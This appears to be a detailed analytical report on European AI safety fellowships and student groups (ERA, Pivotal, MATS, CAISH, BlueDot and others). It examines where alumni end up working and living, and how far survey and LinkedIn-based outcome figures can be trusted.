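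A newer Oxford group, OAISI, became independent in 2024. Its members' page has profiles of current and former organisers, including a co-founder on leave from a degree to work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Organisers are usually a group's most committed members, so their careers are weak evidence of what other members go on to do.

Cambridge's main group, Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), publishes only a list of impressive employers. *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, its advertisement for a six-week course in 2025, names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI as places where alumni work. In a job advertisement that year, CAISH described its goal as a reliable pipeline "from education to real jobs", so the obvious way to measure its success would be to count those jobs.

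The Dutch and Swiss groups' pages have even less on careers. AISIG, in Groningen, presents its activities and some of its members' research. An event page for a Lausanne group's *AI Safety Fellowship* records that 16 people attended in spring 2026, but the programme consisted of four sessions for students, similar to an evening class, with no stipend. One reason groups lose touch with people may be that they have too little for them to do after the introductory course. Finding something for these participants to do was the first priority listed in the announcement of the *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*.

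The only figure from the Nordic countries comes from a six-week bootcamp that a doctoral student and an undergraduate from Aalto University organised in summer 2025, with five weeks online and the last in Finland. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that roughly half of the 12 participants were working in AI safety within about three months, some of them part-time. The organisers had chosen them from about 80 applicants, partly for their ability to contribute soon, and don't mention how many already worked in the field. Participants joined from as far away as East Asia and the American west coast, so the figure doesn't measure what happens to Nordic students.

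Some North American groups have published counts of members who went on to work in AI safety. Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported placing more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26, which it called an outlier year. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that organisers at the University of British Columbia knew of about seven former participants working in the field. Neither count is accompanied by the total number of participants, but a European group could compile a similar minimum count in an afternoon.

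| Destination | Evidence from courses and groups | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| London | UK AISI and Google DeepMind are on CAISH's list | At least one person each, if the jobs are in London |
| The Bay Area | Anthropic is on CAISH's list | At least one person, if the job is at head office |
| European academia | AISIG presents members' research | No count; some of it may be coursework |
| European policy | UK AISI, if the work is on policy | No count |
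| A newly founded organisation | AI Safety Hungary's staff founded Amplify, a marketing agency for groups like theirs | One organisation, but its founders may not be course alumni |
| Work outside AI safety | BlueDot didn't count 219 of 342 people as working on AI safety | An upper limit, which includes students, part-timers and people it couldn't trace |

Even alumni who take jobs in London may not have to move. CAISH expected almost all applicants for its 2025 course to already live in Cambridge or London. In AI Safety Collab's international round that year, London was the most common location, with 32 of 234 participants.

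## Research fellowships and moves to London or the Bay Area

People who finish an introductory course and want a career in AI safety often apply for a research fellowship. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* is the largest record of what fellows do afterwards, covering 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay found them on LinkedIn and went through their profiles by hand. Four of the nine programmes run mainly in Europe: ERA in Cambridge, Pivotal in London, Talos in Brussels, and the fellowship at GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance. About a third of the profiles are from MATS, which is based in Berkeley but also has an office in London.

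Clay picked "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those that could lead straight to a job, and calls the selection somewhat arbitrary. It leaves out ARENA, AI Safety Camp and LASR Labs, although LASR Labs seems to qualify.

### What the 647 profiles cover

The dataset contains only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, including some who were still doing one. Clay estimates that they make up between a third and a half of all alumni, which implies a total of roughly 1,300 to 1,900 across the nine programmes. Coverage probably varies by programme. Clay found 218 people from MATS, which was advertising a total of 446 at around the same time, and 84 from ERA, which has now supported more than 200. The 62 people from Talos may be well over half of its alumni.

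The people Clay couldn't find may have had different careers from the rest. A commenter suspected that many of the missing MATS alumni had left AI safety and didn't list the programme because its name means little to employers in other fields. Others might be senior enough to have removed it from their profiles to avoid messages from strangers. The commenter thought the first explanation more likely. If so, the dataset makes fellows look more committed to AI safety than they are.

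Clay built the dataset during a summer research project, most likely in 2025. Thomas-Walters dates the collection to January 2024 in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, which is almost certainly too early. Talos had only 66 graduates in late 2024, so Clay could hardly have found 62 of them that January. The commenter who mentioned 446 MATS alumni was also quoting a figure that MATS used in the winter of 2025–26.

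From these profiles, Clay estimated that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay made the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and then judging each case, and described it as a rough indication. When a commenter asked how the project defined "working in AI safety", Clay replied that there was no formal definition and that the method was "eyeballing it a bit". Clay thought the figure was plausible because MATS had reported a similar one for its alumni, but said it would be surprising if all nine programmes did as well as MATS.

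The estimate also depends on the alumni missing from the dataset. Eighty per cent of 647 is about 518 people, who would be only 27–40% of all alumni if nobody outside the dataset worked in AI safety. That assumption is extreme, but the true figure could easily be some way below 80%.

Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the labs' safety teams. This is one of the few attempts to count people who trained in AI safety and then took other kinds of work at frontier labs. Some of the 30 may work on security or policy, but Clay didn't publish a breakdown by role or company.

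### Fellows who do another fellowship

Clay's most reliable results are on people who did more than one fellowship, because checking a profile for a second fellowship takes little judgement. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The table gives the figures for MATS and the four programmes that run mainly in Europe.

| Fellowship | Went on to another | Came from another | Either or both | Profiles |
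|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 17 (20.2%) | 8 (9.5%) | 25 (29.8%) | 84 |
| Talos | 12 (19.4%) | 11 (17.7%) | 20 (32.3%) | 62 |
| Pivotal | 10 (14.9%) | 8 (11.9%) | 17 (25.4%) | 67 |
| GovAI | 12 (10.2%) | 15 (12.7%) | 24 (20.3%) | 118 |
| MATS | 15 (6.9%) | 33 (15.1%) | 45 (20.6%) | 218 |
| All nine | 72 (11.1%) | 80 (12.4%) | 139 (21.5%) | 647 |

About 15% of fellows from the four European programmes went on to another fellowship, roughly twice the share at MATS. ERA alumni were the most likely to do so, and Clay describes ERA as a feeder for other programmes. MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship before MATS than after it. The numbers are small, so five fewer people at ERA would lower its share to about 14%. The true shares are probably higher, because some people in the dataset hadn't finished their first fellowship or had only just done so. Clay also notes that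 people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni did another fellowship. One commenter, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS, disagreed and compared doing a second fellowship to doing several internships before graduating. Some people may apply for a second fellowship mainly because it pays them to continue their research. If so, a grant might suit them better than more workshops and another mentor. Profiles don't show why someone did a second fellowship.

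Repeat fellows are a bigger problem for anyone adding up alumni. If every programme on these 647 profiles published a complete list of its alumni, the combined lists would count these people at least 799 times, 23% more than their actual number. The 80 people who had done an earlier fellowship would each appear at least one extra time, as would the 72 who did a later one. Thirteen people had done fellowships both before and after, so they would appear at least three times.

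Clay's table has the same problem on a small scale. Its nine rows add up to 665, 18 more than the stated total, so some people seem to appear under two programmes. Other repeat fellows seem to appear under only one. Clay counts nine direct moves between GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, but only four of the 12 people listed under IAPS had done any other fellowship.

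Double counting affects new organisations too. MATS lists Apollo Research as co-founded by its alumni, and AI Safety Camp also lists founders of Apollo among its alumni. Pivotal lists PRISM Evals, and a MATS alumnus says they co-founded what appears to be the same company. All of these claims can be true, since a founder may have attended both programmes, or co-founders may have attended different ones. But adding up the programmes' lists would count each organisation twice.

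### ERA: 27 fellows out of more than 200

ERA's fellowship takes place in Cambridge, about an hour from London by train, so its alumni could take a London job without moving far. ERA has supported more than 200 people, and its *Alumni outcomes* features 27 former fellows and their employers. The breakdown below groups these 27 by the location of their employer's main office.

| Main office | Fellows | Employers |
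|---|---|---|
| London | 6 | UK AISI (three fellows), Apollo Research, Conjecture, Entrepreneur First |
| London or Oxford | 4 | GovAI |
| The Bay Area | 4 | Constellation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Coefficient Giving, the Center for AI Safety |
| Elsewhere in North America | 6 | RAND (two fellows), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harvard, Mila in Montreal, the US AI Safety Institute |
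| No single obvious base | 7 | The Institute for Law & AI (two fellows), the Future of Life Institute, IAPS, Rethink Priorities, Timaeus, *Inference Magazine* |

Six to ten of the 27 work for organisations based in London, and four for organisations based in the Bay Area. None of the employers seems to have its main office in mainland Europe, although some have staff there.

The 27 are at most 13% of ERA's alumni, and ERA selected them because they work on reducing risks from advanced AI at organisations it considers influential, so their locations aren't good evidence that ERA alumni in general are about twice as likely to choose London. The page wouldn't include someone who returned to a software job in Warsaw or was still applying for jobs. ERA's team said of an earlier set of profiles, published in 2023, that they were meant to help potential applicants and were not proof of impact. The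 team was evaluating the programme's impact separately and thought it might publish the results. The current alumni page has testimonials from 12 fellows but no evaluation.

As with AI Safety Camp's list, people may not live near their employer's main office. RAND's headquarters are in California, but RAND Europe is in Cambridge, so either of the two fellows listed at RAND could have stayed in Cambridge after training there. The seven people in the last row could live almost anywhere.

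At least one entry is out of date. ERA lists a fellow at GovAI, but according to a longer profile higher up the page, that person has since moved to Microsoft to work on AI governance. Correcting this would reduce the GovAI group from four to three and add an employer near Seattle. Another entry uses an old name for the US AI Safety Institute, which the American government renamed in 2025, so that entry may also be out of date. There are only 27 people, so two or three such corrections would change the comparison between cities.

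Some of the entries may not be lasting jobs. GovAI runs a fellowship as well as employing researchers, and Clay found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI. An alumnus listed under "Centre for the Governance of AI" could therefore have been doing another fellowship when ERA compiled the list.

As with ARENA, alumni's current addresses alone wouldn't show whether ERA draws people to London. ERA presumably knows where its fellows lived when they applied, because it had to arrange their travel or visas, but its alumni page doesn't list their countries of origin.

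### Pivotal: a fellowship that moved to London

Pivotal moved its fellowship to London, but not the whole organisation. It began as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) and ran its first fellowships from Switzerland. In 2024, it took the name Pivotal and held its fourth fellowship in London, for nine weeks in July and August.

A commenter asked why Pivotal would leave Switzerland when London already had many similar programmes and mainland Europe had few. One of Pivotal's directors replied that it was mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. Pivotal wanted its fellows to spend the summer among other researchers, particularly at LISA. Access to mentors mattered less, because Pivotal expected most fellows to meet their mentors by video call in either country.

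The director also said that fellowships alone were not a good way to build a new centre for this kind of work, because they run for only part of the year and few people stay in the area afterwards. This impression comes from a small organisation that had already decided to move, but that had also run three fellowships outside the main centres. It suggests that training people somewhere isn't enough to make them stay if there are few local jobs. Pivotal also saw value in variety and was considering other projects outside London.

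By spring 2026, Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven cohorts. It says they have gone on to UK AISI, GovAI, SaferAI, IAPS, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. A "handful" founded organisations, including PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai. Others started PhDs at Oxford, Stanford, the Swiss university EPFL and the Max Planck institutes in Germany. Pivotal doesn't say how many alumni took each of these paths or what the rest are doing.

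Three of the four named institutions are in Europe, which is stronger evidence of alumni entering European academia than most programmes offer. But Pivotal also accepted people working on biosecurity, so some of the PhDs could be on pandemics, and some of the 129 alumni may never have planned to work on AI.

Several of the outcomes are further training. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship next to ordinary employers, and its call for summer 2025 said that fellows had joined fellowships at MATS, IAPS and GovAI. Clay's figures give a rough idea of how common this is, as ten of the 67 Pivotal fellows in the dataset later did another fellowship. Pivotal also pays for extensions of up to six months, and it accepted about 90% of extension applicants in one recent cohort. Many of its newest alumni could therefore be in London because Pivotal was still supporting them there.

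Pivotal's move created an unusual chance to test whether a programme's location affects where people settle. Pivotal trained its first three cohorts under a Swiss programme and the next four in London. If it looked up where everyone lived two years after their fellowship and found a much higher share of the later cohorts living in London, that would suggest that training there had made a difference. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because the number of AI safety jobs in London grew over the same years and the London fellowship may have attracted applicants who already wanted to live there. But it would be better evidence than any of the programmes has so far, and Pivotal would need to trace only 129 people.

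### MATS

European trainees who want to do technical research often aim for MATS. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. Participants work with an experienced mentor for about three months and can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

Clay counted nine direct moves between MATS and AI Safety Camp, seven between MATS and ARENA, six between MATS and ERA, and four between MATS and Talos. The counts combine both directions, but MATS fellows were more likely to have done another programme before MATS than after it, so most of these people probably did MATS second. GovAI has a similar position in policy, with 13 moves to or from ERA, seven with Talos and four with Pivotal. Because GovAI is in the UK, many policy researchers can take the next step after a European fellowship without leaving the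 region.

MATS has surveyed its alumni more thoroughly than most programmes. In 2024, it asked everyone from its first four cohorts about their careers, and 72 people (46%) replied before it reported the results. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable, though two more alumni with such jobs replied too late to be included. Because the 49% includes interns, the share with permanent jobs in alignment or control was smaller.

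The independent researchers are hard to locate because they have no employer whose address could serve as a clue, and many live on grants they could spend in any city. A list of employers like ERA's would leave out almost three in ten of the people who answered. Some of their descriptions mention a place. One was doing a PhD at Imperial College London, another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, and a third had joined the LISA office as a result of MATS. MATS didn't report how many people were in each city.

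MATS advertised newer figures in the winter of 2025–26, saying that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. In a version of the announcement sent to a mailing list, MATS specified that these percentages covered only people who had graduated before 2025. The cutoff is sensible because it gives people time to find a job, but a reader of the first version would have assumed that the figures applied to all 446 fellows.

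On its website, MATS now puts the share working in the field at 75% and doesn't mention a cutoff. The fall from 80% could mean that more alumni are leaving or that jobs are harder to get. It could also mean that MATS has started including recent graduates, in which case nothing may have changed for the older ones. Extensions could also affect the figure, since MATS says it accepts over 80% of fellows for one and doesn't say whether research it is still funding counts as working in the field.

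MATS's co-director said in a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit that the organisation was working on an updated impact analysis. In the job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS says its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". It wants someone to set up regular collection of data on fellows' careers, but the advertisement doesn't mention recording where fellows live. The new analyst was due to start by December 2026, so the first results will probably take until 2027.

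### The 2025 survey and its frontier-lab figures

A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. An unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions (2026) reports results for 106 of them. It looks like internal work, but it isn't clear whether MATS has approved the conclusions.

The analysis has a "frontier lab" column, with cohort values between 50% and 100%, and a column for AI safety organisations, but the definitions of both are missing. The "frontier lab" values can't be the share of respondents who worked at frontier labs. That would be about 86 of the 106 respondents (81%), but about 101 of the 106 also appear in the column for AI safety organisations, and few people have two full-time employers.

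We can check one cohort against an earlier report. Four people from the spring 2024 extension phase answered the 2025 survey, and all four count under "frontier lab". But when MATS followed up 18 fellows from that extension five months after it ended, only one had joined a frontier lab, and that person wasn't working on safety. It seems more likely that the column measures something else, such as where people hoped to work, than that frontier labs hired three more fellows in the following months.

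Even the more plausible column, for AI safety organisations, doesn't match the accompanying text. The table gives the share of each cohort that worked at one as 83–100%, while the text gives it as 50–80% or more. A third of the respondents were from the two most recent cohorts, who had barely finished the programme or were still on an extension. The author warns that the alumni who responded were probably the more successful and engaged ones.

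Thirty-two respondents to the survey said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CVs, 24 that it had given them professional contacts, and 21 that a mentor had provided a reference. Contacts and references are likely to be most useful near the people who provide them, so a summer in Berkeley may well make it easier to get a job there.

### Six destinations

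The table below brings together the evidence from all three programmes. Where it relies on employers, the same caution about head offices applies.

| Destination | ERA | Pivotal | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Six of the 27 featured fellows, plus up to four at GovAI | UK AISI and Google DeepMind; no count | Google DeepMind, UK AISI, Apollo, Conjecture and the Center on Long-Term Risk; no count |
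| The Bay Area | Four of the 27 | A PhD at Stanford; no other clear case | Eleven named employers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and METR; no count |
| European academia | No European university among the employers | PhDs at Oxford, EPFL and Max Planck; no count | At least two doctoral or graduate students in the 2024 survey |
| European policy | Up to four at GovAI | GovAI and SaferAI; no count | SaferAI, and UK AISI if the work is on policy; no count |
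| A newly founded organisation | None named | A "handful" of founders; three organisations | About 10% of those who finished before 2025 |
| Work outside AI safety | No count, because ERA features only people in the field | No count | Up to 25%, including anyone still looking for a job |

MATS names about twice as many employers in the Bay Area as in London, as might be expected of a programme that began in Berkeley. But the Bay Area has many small research groups, and each would count as one employer if it had a single alumnus, just as UK AISI would if it had 30. The MATS column also includes Americans who never lived in Europe. MATS says roughly half of its fellows are international but doesn't report how many are European.

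### London, Berkeley or neither

No programme has published the share of its fellows who live in London, the Bay Area or anywhere else after they finish. Clay's published tables don't include locations either, but LinkedIn profiles usually do. Clay offers to share the raw data with people who explain how they would use it, so someone could probably make a first estimate by rechecking those profiles.

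The closest thing to a count by city covers people who were still in training. From April to July 2024, 36 MATS fellows did a four-month extension after the main programme. MATS reports that 45% of them (16 people) signed up to work at LISA in London, 11% (four) worked at an office in Berkeley, and 45% (16) worked remotely. Four times as many fellows chose London as Berkeley, even though MATS is run from California.

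London had practical advantages for this group. It had traditionally been the centre of the extension, so fellows could stay near others from their cohort, and MATS had two research managers there to help them. Signing up for LISA didn't always mean working there, as only 58% of the London group used the office regularly and 17% rarely or never used it. None of this shows where the 16 went when their funding ran out.

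Visas were one of the main reasons for the split. According to MATS, fellows could get permission to do independent research in London for up to six months, whereas the United States usually limited foreign visitors to three. The extension lasted four months, so a European who had spent the winter in Berkeley could finish a project in London without an employer to sponsor them, but not in California. MATS now helps fellows with immigration for its Berkeley office, according to its advertisement for the autumn 2026 programme, so visas may keep fewer people away during the fellowship itself, but fellows would still need a way to stay for a job.

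Those who worked remotely mostly cited visas and personal reasons. Some already lived in the United States, so immigration rules were not their obstacle, but they preferred to stay where they were rather than join the Berkeley office. They didn't explain why, though it seems reasonable to guess that some had partners or homes they didn't want to leave.

Near the end of the extension, 16 fellows answered a survey about their plans. Between 30% and 50% of them raised concerns about visas or geography, including the shortage of opportunities outside the Bay Area and the difficulty of getting permission to work in the United States. Fellows from outside the US consistently raised these problems. At least 60% worried about whether they had enough experience and about the intense competition for jobs. Someone who expects to apply for 30 posts before getting an offer may have little choice about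 which city they work in.

Of the 18 fellows whom MATS contacted five months after the extension, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no paid work. MATS found no clear case of a fellow joining a frontier lab as planned, although many had wanted to, and such jobs might have taken some of them to San Francisco. The MATS report gives two figures for the share who had joined established safety organisations, 6% and about 17%, which would be one person or three.

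Mentors also influence where fellows go, sometimes more than the fellows themselves do. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS placed fellows in Berkeley, in London or online, depending on their mentor's preference. Its co-director wrote in a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit that mentors were the programme's main clients, since they volunteer their time and are harder to find than strong fellows. A European whose chosen mentor works in Berkeley may therefore spend three months there without having particularly wanted to go to California.

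The shortage of mentors continues after the fellowship. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations hired very selectively because they had too few senior researchers to supervise junior staff. Interviewees also thought AI was taking over some of the simpler work and raising the standard expected of people. If junior researchers can only get jobs where somebody has time to supervise them, they will probably concentrate in the few cities with many senior researchers. Pivotal's experience of mentoring by video call suggests that distance matters less during a short fellowship, though employers may be less willing to supervise new staff remotely.

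Pay comes up surprisingly little. The fellows in the 2024 extension worried about whether their funding was stable, how to pay for computing power and how long they could depend on grants, but MATS doesn't report anyone comparing salaries in London and San Francisco. That may be because respondents were asked about uncertainties in general rather than about moving. The survey also mainly reached people who had chosen LISA for the extension, so those who had already settled in California, perhaps for a much higher salary, had little chance to say so.

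## What alumni surveys can and cannot show

Even a survey that asked fellows where they lived would miss those who didn't reply, and it couldn't show whether the programme had influenced their choice of city. Thomas-Walters, who audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, found that most alumni figures have both problems. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

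### What the 17 programmes published

Thomas-Walters used AI to search for each programme's published results, then checked every figure against the live page. Five of the 17 programmes train people mainly in Europe: ARENA and LASR Labs in London, ERA and CAISH's MARS programme in Cambridge, and Talos, whose fellows meet in Brussels. AI Safety Camp began in Europe but now runs online. BlueDot also teaches mostly online, though 80,000 Hours lists it as a London organisation. The audit did not cover ML4Good, Pivotal or GovAI's fellowship.

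The table adds ML4Good for comparison, based on what its programme director wrote in a comment under the audit.

| What the programme published | Programmes, out of 17 | ML4Good |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 | No, but it plans one |
| The response rate for the survey behind its career figures | 2 | Yes |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 | Yes |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 | No; it chose them before the survey |
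| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 | Yes |

These counts cover only what programmes publish, and some programmes may know more about their alumni. The counts still show how little an applicant or a small donor can check.

Thomas-Walters also noticed that the highest percentages appeared in the least detailed documents. LASR's 90% comes from recruitment posts and Talos's 70% from a donation appeal, while MATS and ARENA, which publish full reports, give lower figures and discuss their limitations. Advertisements have little room to explain methods, but they could link to a page that does.

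Better-funded programmes also seemed to share less information. AI Safety Camp has a small budget and published an outside assessment in full, whereas BlueDot has raised $35 million and explains much less about its headline figure. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, replied that AI Safety Camp probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that well-funded programmes have less reason to do so. Kidd added that MATS has the most money of the 17 programmes and tries to share a lot of data. Kidd's explanation seems plausible, but it also means that donors get the least public evidence from the best-funded programmes.

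### A percentage without a denominator

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact still stated on its homepage that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months", a figure Thomas-Walters had criticised. The page didn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates.

Two other numbers on the homepage make the 25% harder to interpret. BlueDot Impact says that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. If the 25% applied to all its alumni, it would cover more than 2,500 people, who could make up most of the field. Some of them may work on biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches, but the 25% seems more likely to describe a smaller group. For example, if 400 recent graduates answered a survey and 100 of them had found a suitable role, the figure would be correct for that group, but we would know little about the other 9,600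 or more alumni.

The wording also leaves unclear whether graduates who already worked in the field when they took a course count as having landed a role. BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving their jobs to enter the field. Someone living on such a grant could reasonably describe it as a new role, though BlueDot would be paying for it.

BlueDot can do better than this, as its much fuller account of the 2022 alignment course shows.

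### The people who don't answer

The 2024 MATS survey is one of the few that let readers work out how much non-response matters. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni it covered, so there were about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 56 (78%) were working on alignment, including interns and independent researchers. The survey doesn't show what the other 85 or so alumni were doing.

If none of the 85 worked on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it would be 141 out of 157, or 90%. The general formula is:

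share of all alumni = (response rate × share among respondents) + (non-response rate × share among non-respondents)

The overall share is 0.46 × 0.78 plus 0.54 times the unknown share among alumni who didn't answer. If that unknown share is 40%, the overall share is 57%, and if it is 60%, the overall share is 68%. The published 78% is correct for all alumni only if the share among those who didn't answer is also 78%.

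The gap between the lowest and highest possible values equals the share of people who didn't answer, which is 54 percentage points here. A longer questionnaire doesn't reduce it. For AI Safety Camp's survey, which about 10% of participants answered, the gap is about 90 points. For ARENA's last survey it is zero because everyone replied, but most of them hadn't yet looked for a job.

Non-response would matter just as much for location. Suppose MATS had asked alumni which city they lived in, and 40% of respondents lived in London and 20% in the Bay Area. London's share of all alumni could be anywhere from 18% to 72%, and the Bay Area's from 9% to 63%, so without other information we couldn't tell which had more alumni.

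The extremes are unlikely, and the true figure is probably lower than the published one. People who have left the field have the least reason to answer. They may no longer read the alumni mailing list, they gain nothing from staying in touch, and some may be uncomfortable telling a programme that supported them that they have left. For the same reason, the unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 survey treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

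The 2024 survey has a small sign of this. Two alumni who were working on making AI more capable replied late, and including them would have raised that group's share from 1.4% to 4.1%, though that is still only three people, too few to prove anything. MATS thought including them would be misleading because it had left out several other late replies. People who reply late often resemble those who never reply, so it would be useful to see all the late answers together.

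Some unhappy alumni do respond. One told MATS that the experience had been slightly negative and had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community. Another had been applying for jobs in the field for years and was beginning to doubt they would add much. Very successful alumni may also be too busy to fill in a form, which would make the published figure too low, but there are probably fewer of them.

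### What tracing misses

Looking alumni up online doesn't require them to reply. MATS said in a comment under its report that it was doing this separately, because the survey was incomplete and alumni's jobs were usually public. The results depend on where the search starts. BlueDot and Arb started from lists of participants, so they knew how many people they had failed to find, whereas Clay started from people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn and could only estimate how many were missing.

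Alumni who ignore surveys are probably often the same ones missing from a trace of profiles. If both methods suggest that about 80% of alumni have stayed in the field, the results may match because both methods missed the same people.

Tracing can also place alumni in the wrong city. People often leave an old city on their profile after moving, and a remote worker may list the employer's city instead of their own. Government employees may say very little about their work. A tracer can reduce these errors by recording "unknown" when a profile is old or vague, but the unknowns then create the same uncertainty as survey non-response. If the location of 30% of alumni is unknown, London's true share could fall anywhere within a range of 30 percentage points.

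### Where alumni are, and why

Suppose a software engineer from Warsaw does a research fellowship in London and works at UK AISI eighteen months later. A good survey can establish this. It is harder to establish whether she would have moved to London without the fellowship, and whether UK AISI would have hired someone just as good if she hadn't applied.

Thomas-Walters argues that Marta's job counts as growth for the field only if the answer to both questions is no. If she would have got there by herself a year later, the fellowship has saved a year, which has some value but isn't growth.

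If UK AISI would have filled the post anyway, London would have had the same number of AI safety researchers without Marta's fellowship, but Warsaw still lost an engineer. A training programme could therefore contribute to brain drain from one city without increasing the number of researchers in another.

Programmes that address the first question usually ask participants. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" could mean a 10% chance, so combining the two answers makes the result hard to use. The figures on speed are more specific. Ten per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These are still guesses about what would have happened without MATS, and respondents have reason to feel grateful to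 the programme, which may bias their answers.

Thomas-Walters thought the most revealing finding in that survey was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have gone into alignment research anyway, in which case MATS may be presenting its success at selecting people as its effect on them. That worry is reasonable, but these alumni may also have been willing to give up the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, because they expected the mentoring to help them a great deal.

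A member of Coefficient Giving's team writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that surveys and many conversations suggest past programmes had large effects on people who now work on AI risk. This evidence can show which programmes successful people remember. But a survey that reaches only people now in the field leaves out everyone who attended the same programmes and went elsewhere, so it can't show how often a programme works.

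Almost nobody has tried to find out who organisations would have hired instead. The closest attempt Thomas-Walters found was by 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering. This makes it less likely that these organisations would have hired the same people anyway, though they may have had other good candidates.

How much replacement matters depends on what kind of people are scarce. Weronika Żurek reviewed the published evidence in spring 2026 for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* and suggested that the field lacked senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers more than junior researchers. She also found that many of the sources were outdated or unreliable. If she is right, a junior researcher who takes a job will often displace a candidate who is nearly as good, while an experienced manager may fill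 a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

Thomas-Walters proposes asking hiring managers, when they appoint someone, who else reached the final stage and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. The survey could be almost as short as one question. It wouldn't capture the time programmes save employers by identifying good candidates, a separate benefit that a commenter raised. Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a real service and suggested asking managers what it would have cost to find the same person themselves.

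### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters suggests testing whether a programme changed people's careers by comparing the weakest applicants it admitted with the strongest it rejected. The two groups should be very similar, because selection is imprecise. Thomas-Walters cites a set of 60 ratings of junior researchers in which the two who later did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The analysis of admissions at MATS (2026) found that application data explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who was admitted but not how well they did.

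In an invented example, a fellowship scores its applicants out of 100 and admits the 30 who get at least 80. Eighteen months later, 24 of the 30 (80%) work full-time on AI safety, and the fellowship advertises this figure. An evaluator then compares only people near the cutoff. Nine of the 15 fellows who scored 80–82 (60%) work on AI safety, as do six of the 15 rejected applicants who scored 77–79 (40%). The difference of 20 percentage points is a much better estimate of the fellowship's effect than 80%, because it accounts for how many similar people work on AI safety without having done the fellowship.

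The 20-percentage-point difference still slightly overstates the fellowship's effect, because the fellows scored three points higher on average than the comparison group. Suppose that, among people on the same side of the cutoff, each extra point goes with a two-percentage-point rise in the chance of working on AI safety. The difference in scores would then explain six of the 20 percentage points, leaving 14 for the fellowship. This method, called regression discontinuity, estimates how outcomes rise with the score on each side of the cutoff, then measures the jump at the cutoff. In 2018, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used it to study early-career research grants, and Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee used it to study a start-up accelerator.

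The evaluator could use the same two groups to study location. If half of the fellows near the cutoff lived in London eighteen months later, compared with 30% of the near-miss applicants, that would suggest the fellowship had drawn people there. Unlike a count of alumni in London, this comparison accounts for the many applicants who already lived there, since they should make up about the same share of both groups.

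### Why this would be hard in practice

With 15 people on each side, the 20-point difference in the example could easily be due to chance. A standard calculation gives a range from a 15-point reduction to a 55-point increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point difference, the evaluator would need about 95 people on each side, and a full regression discontinuity would need more. A programme with 15 fellows near the cutoff in each cohort would need more than six cohorts to reach 95. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling data from several programmes, although the evaluator could then no longer tell which of them works best.

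A small study could also do harm if people misread it. One commenter worried that funders would conclude a programme doesn't work when the study was too small to detect a realistic effect. Another pointed out that failing to find an effect isn't evidence that there is none, and that statisticians have separate tests for showing the absence of an effect.

A programme may also have no single cutoff. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and a combined score decided which 600 or so reached the final stage. Mentors then ranked their own applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. The cutoff at 600 is clear but useless for this purpose, because people just above it had almost no chance of getting in. An evaluator would have to compare the waiting list with the lowest-ranked people who got offers, ideally under the same mentor, and separately handle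 anyone who later got a place from the waiting list.

Rejected applicants may also get training later. Larkin (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that programmes take applications once or twice a year, so someone who narrowly misses a place can reapply well before the eighteen months are up, or go to a different fellowship. If they do, the comparison would measure the effect of one particular place when several others were available, and would understate the programmes' combined effect.

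Some applicants also miss out for reasons unrelated to ability, such as visas, funding, timing and being in the wrong place (*how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants*). Including them would badly distort a comparison of where accepted and rejected applicants end up living. Someone rejected by a London programme because they couldn't get a British visa, for example, is unlikely to live in London later, whatever the effect of the training. Evaluators would need to know why each applicant was rejected so that they could exclude these people.

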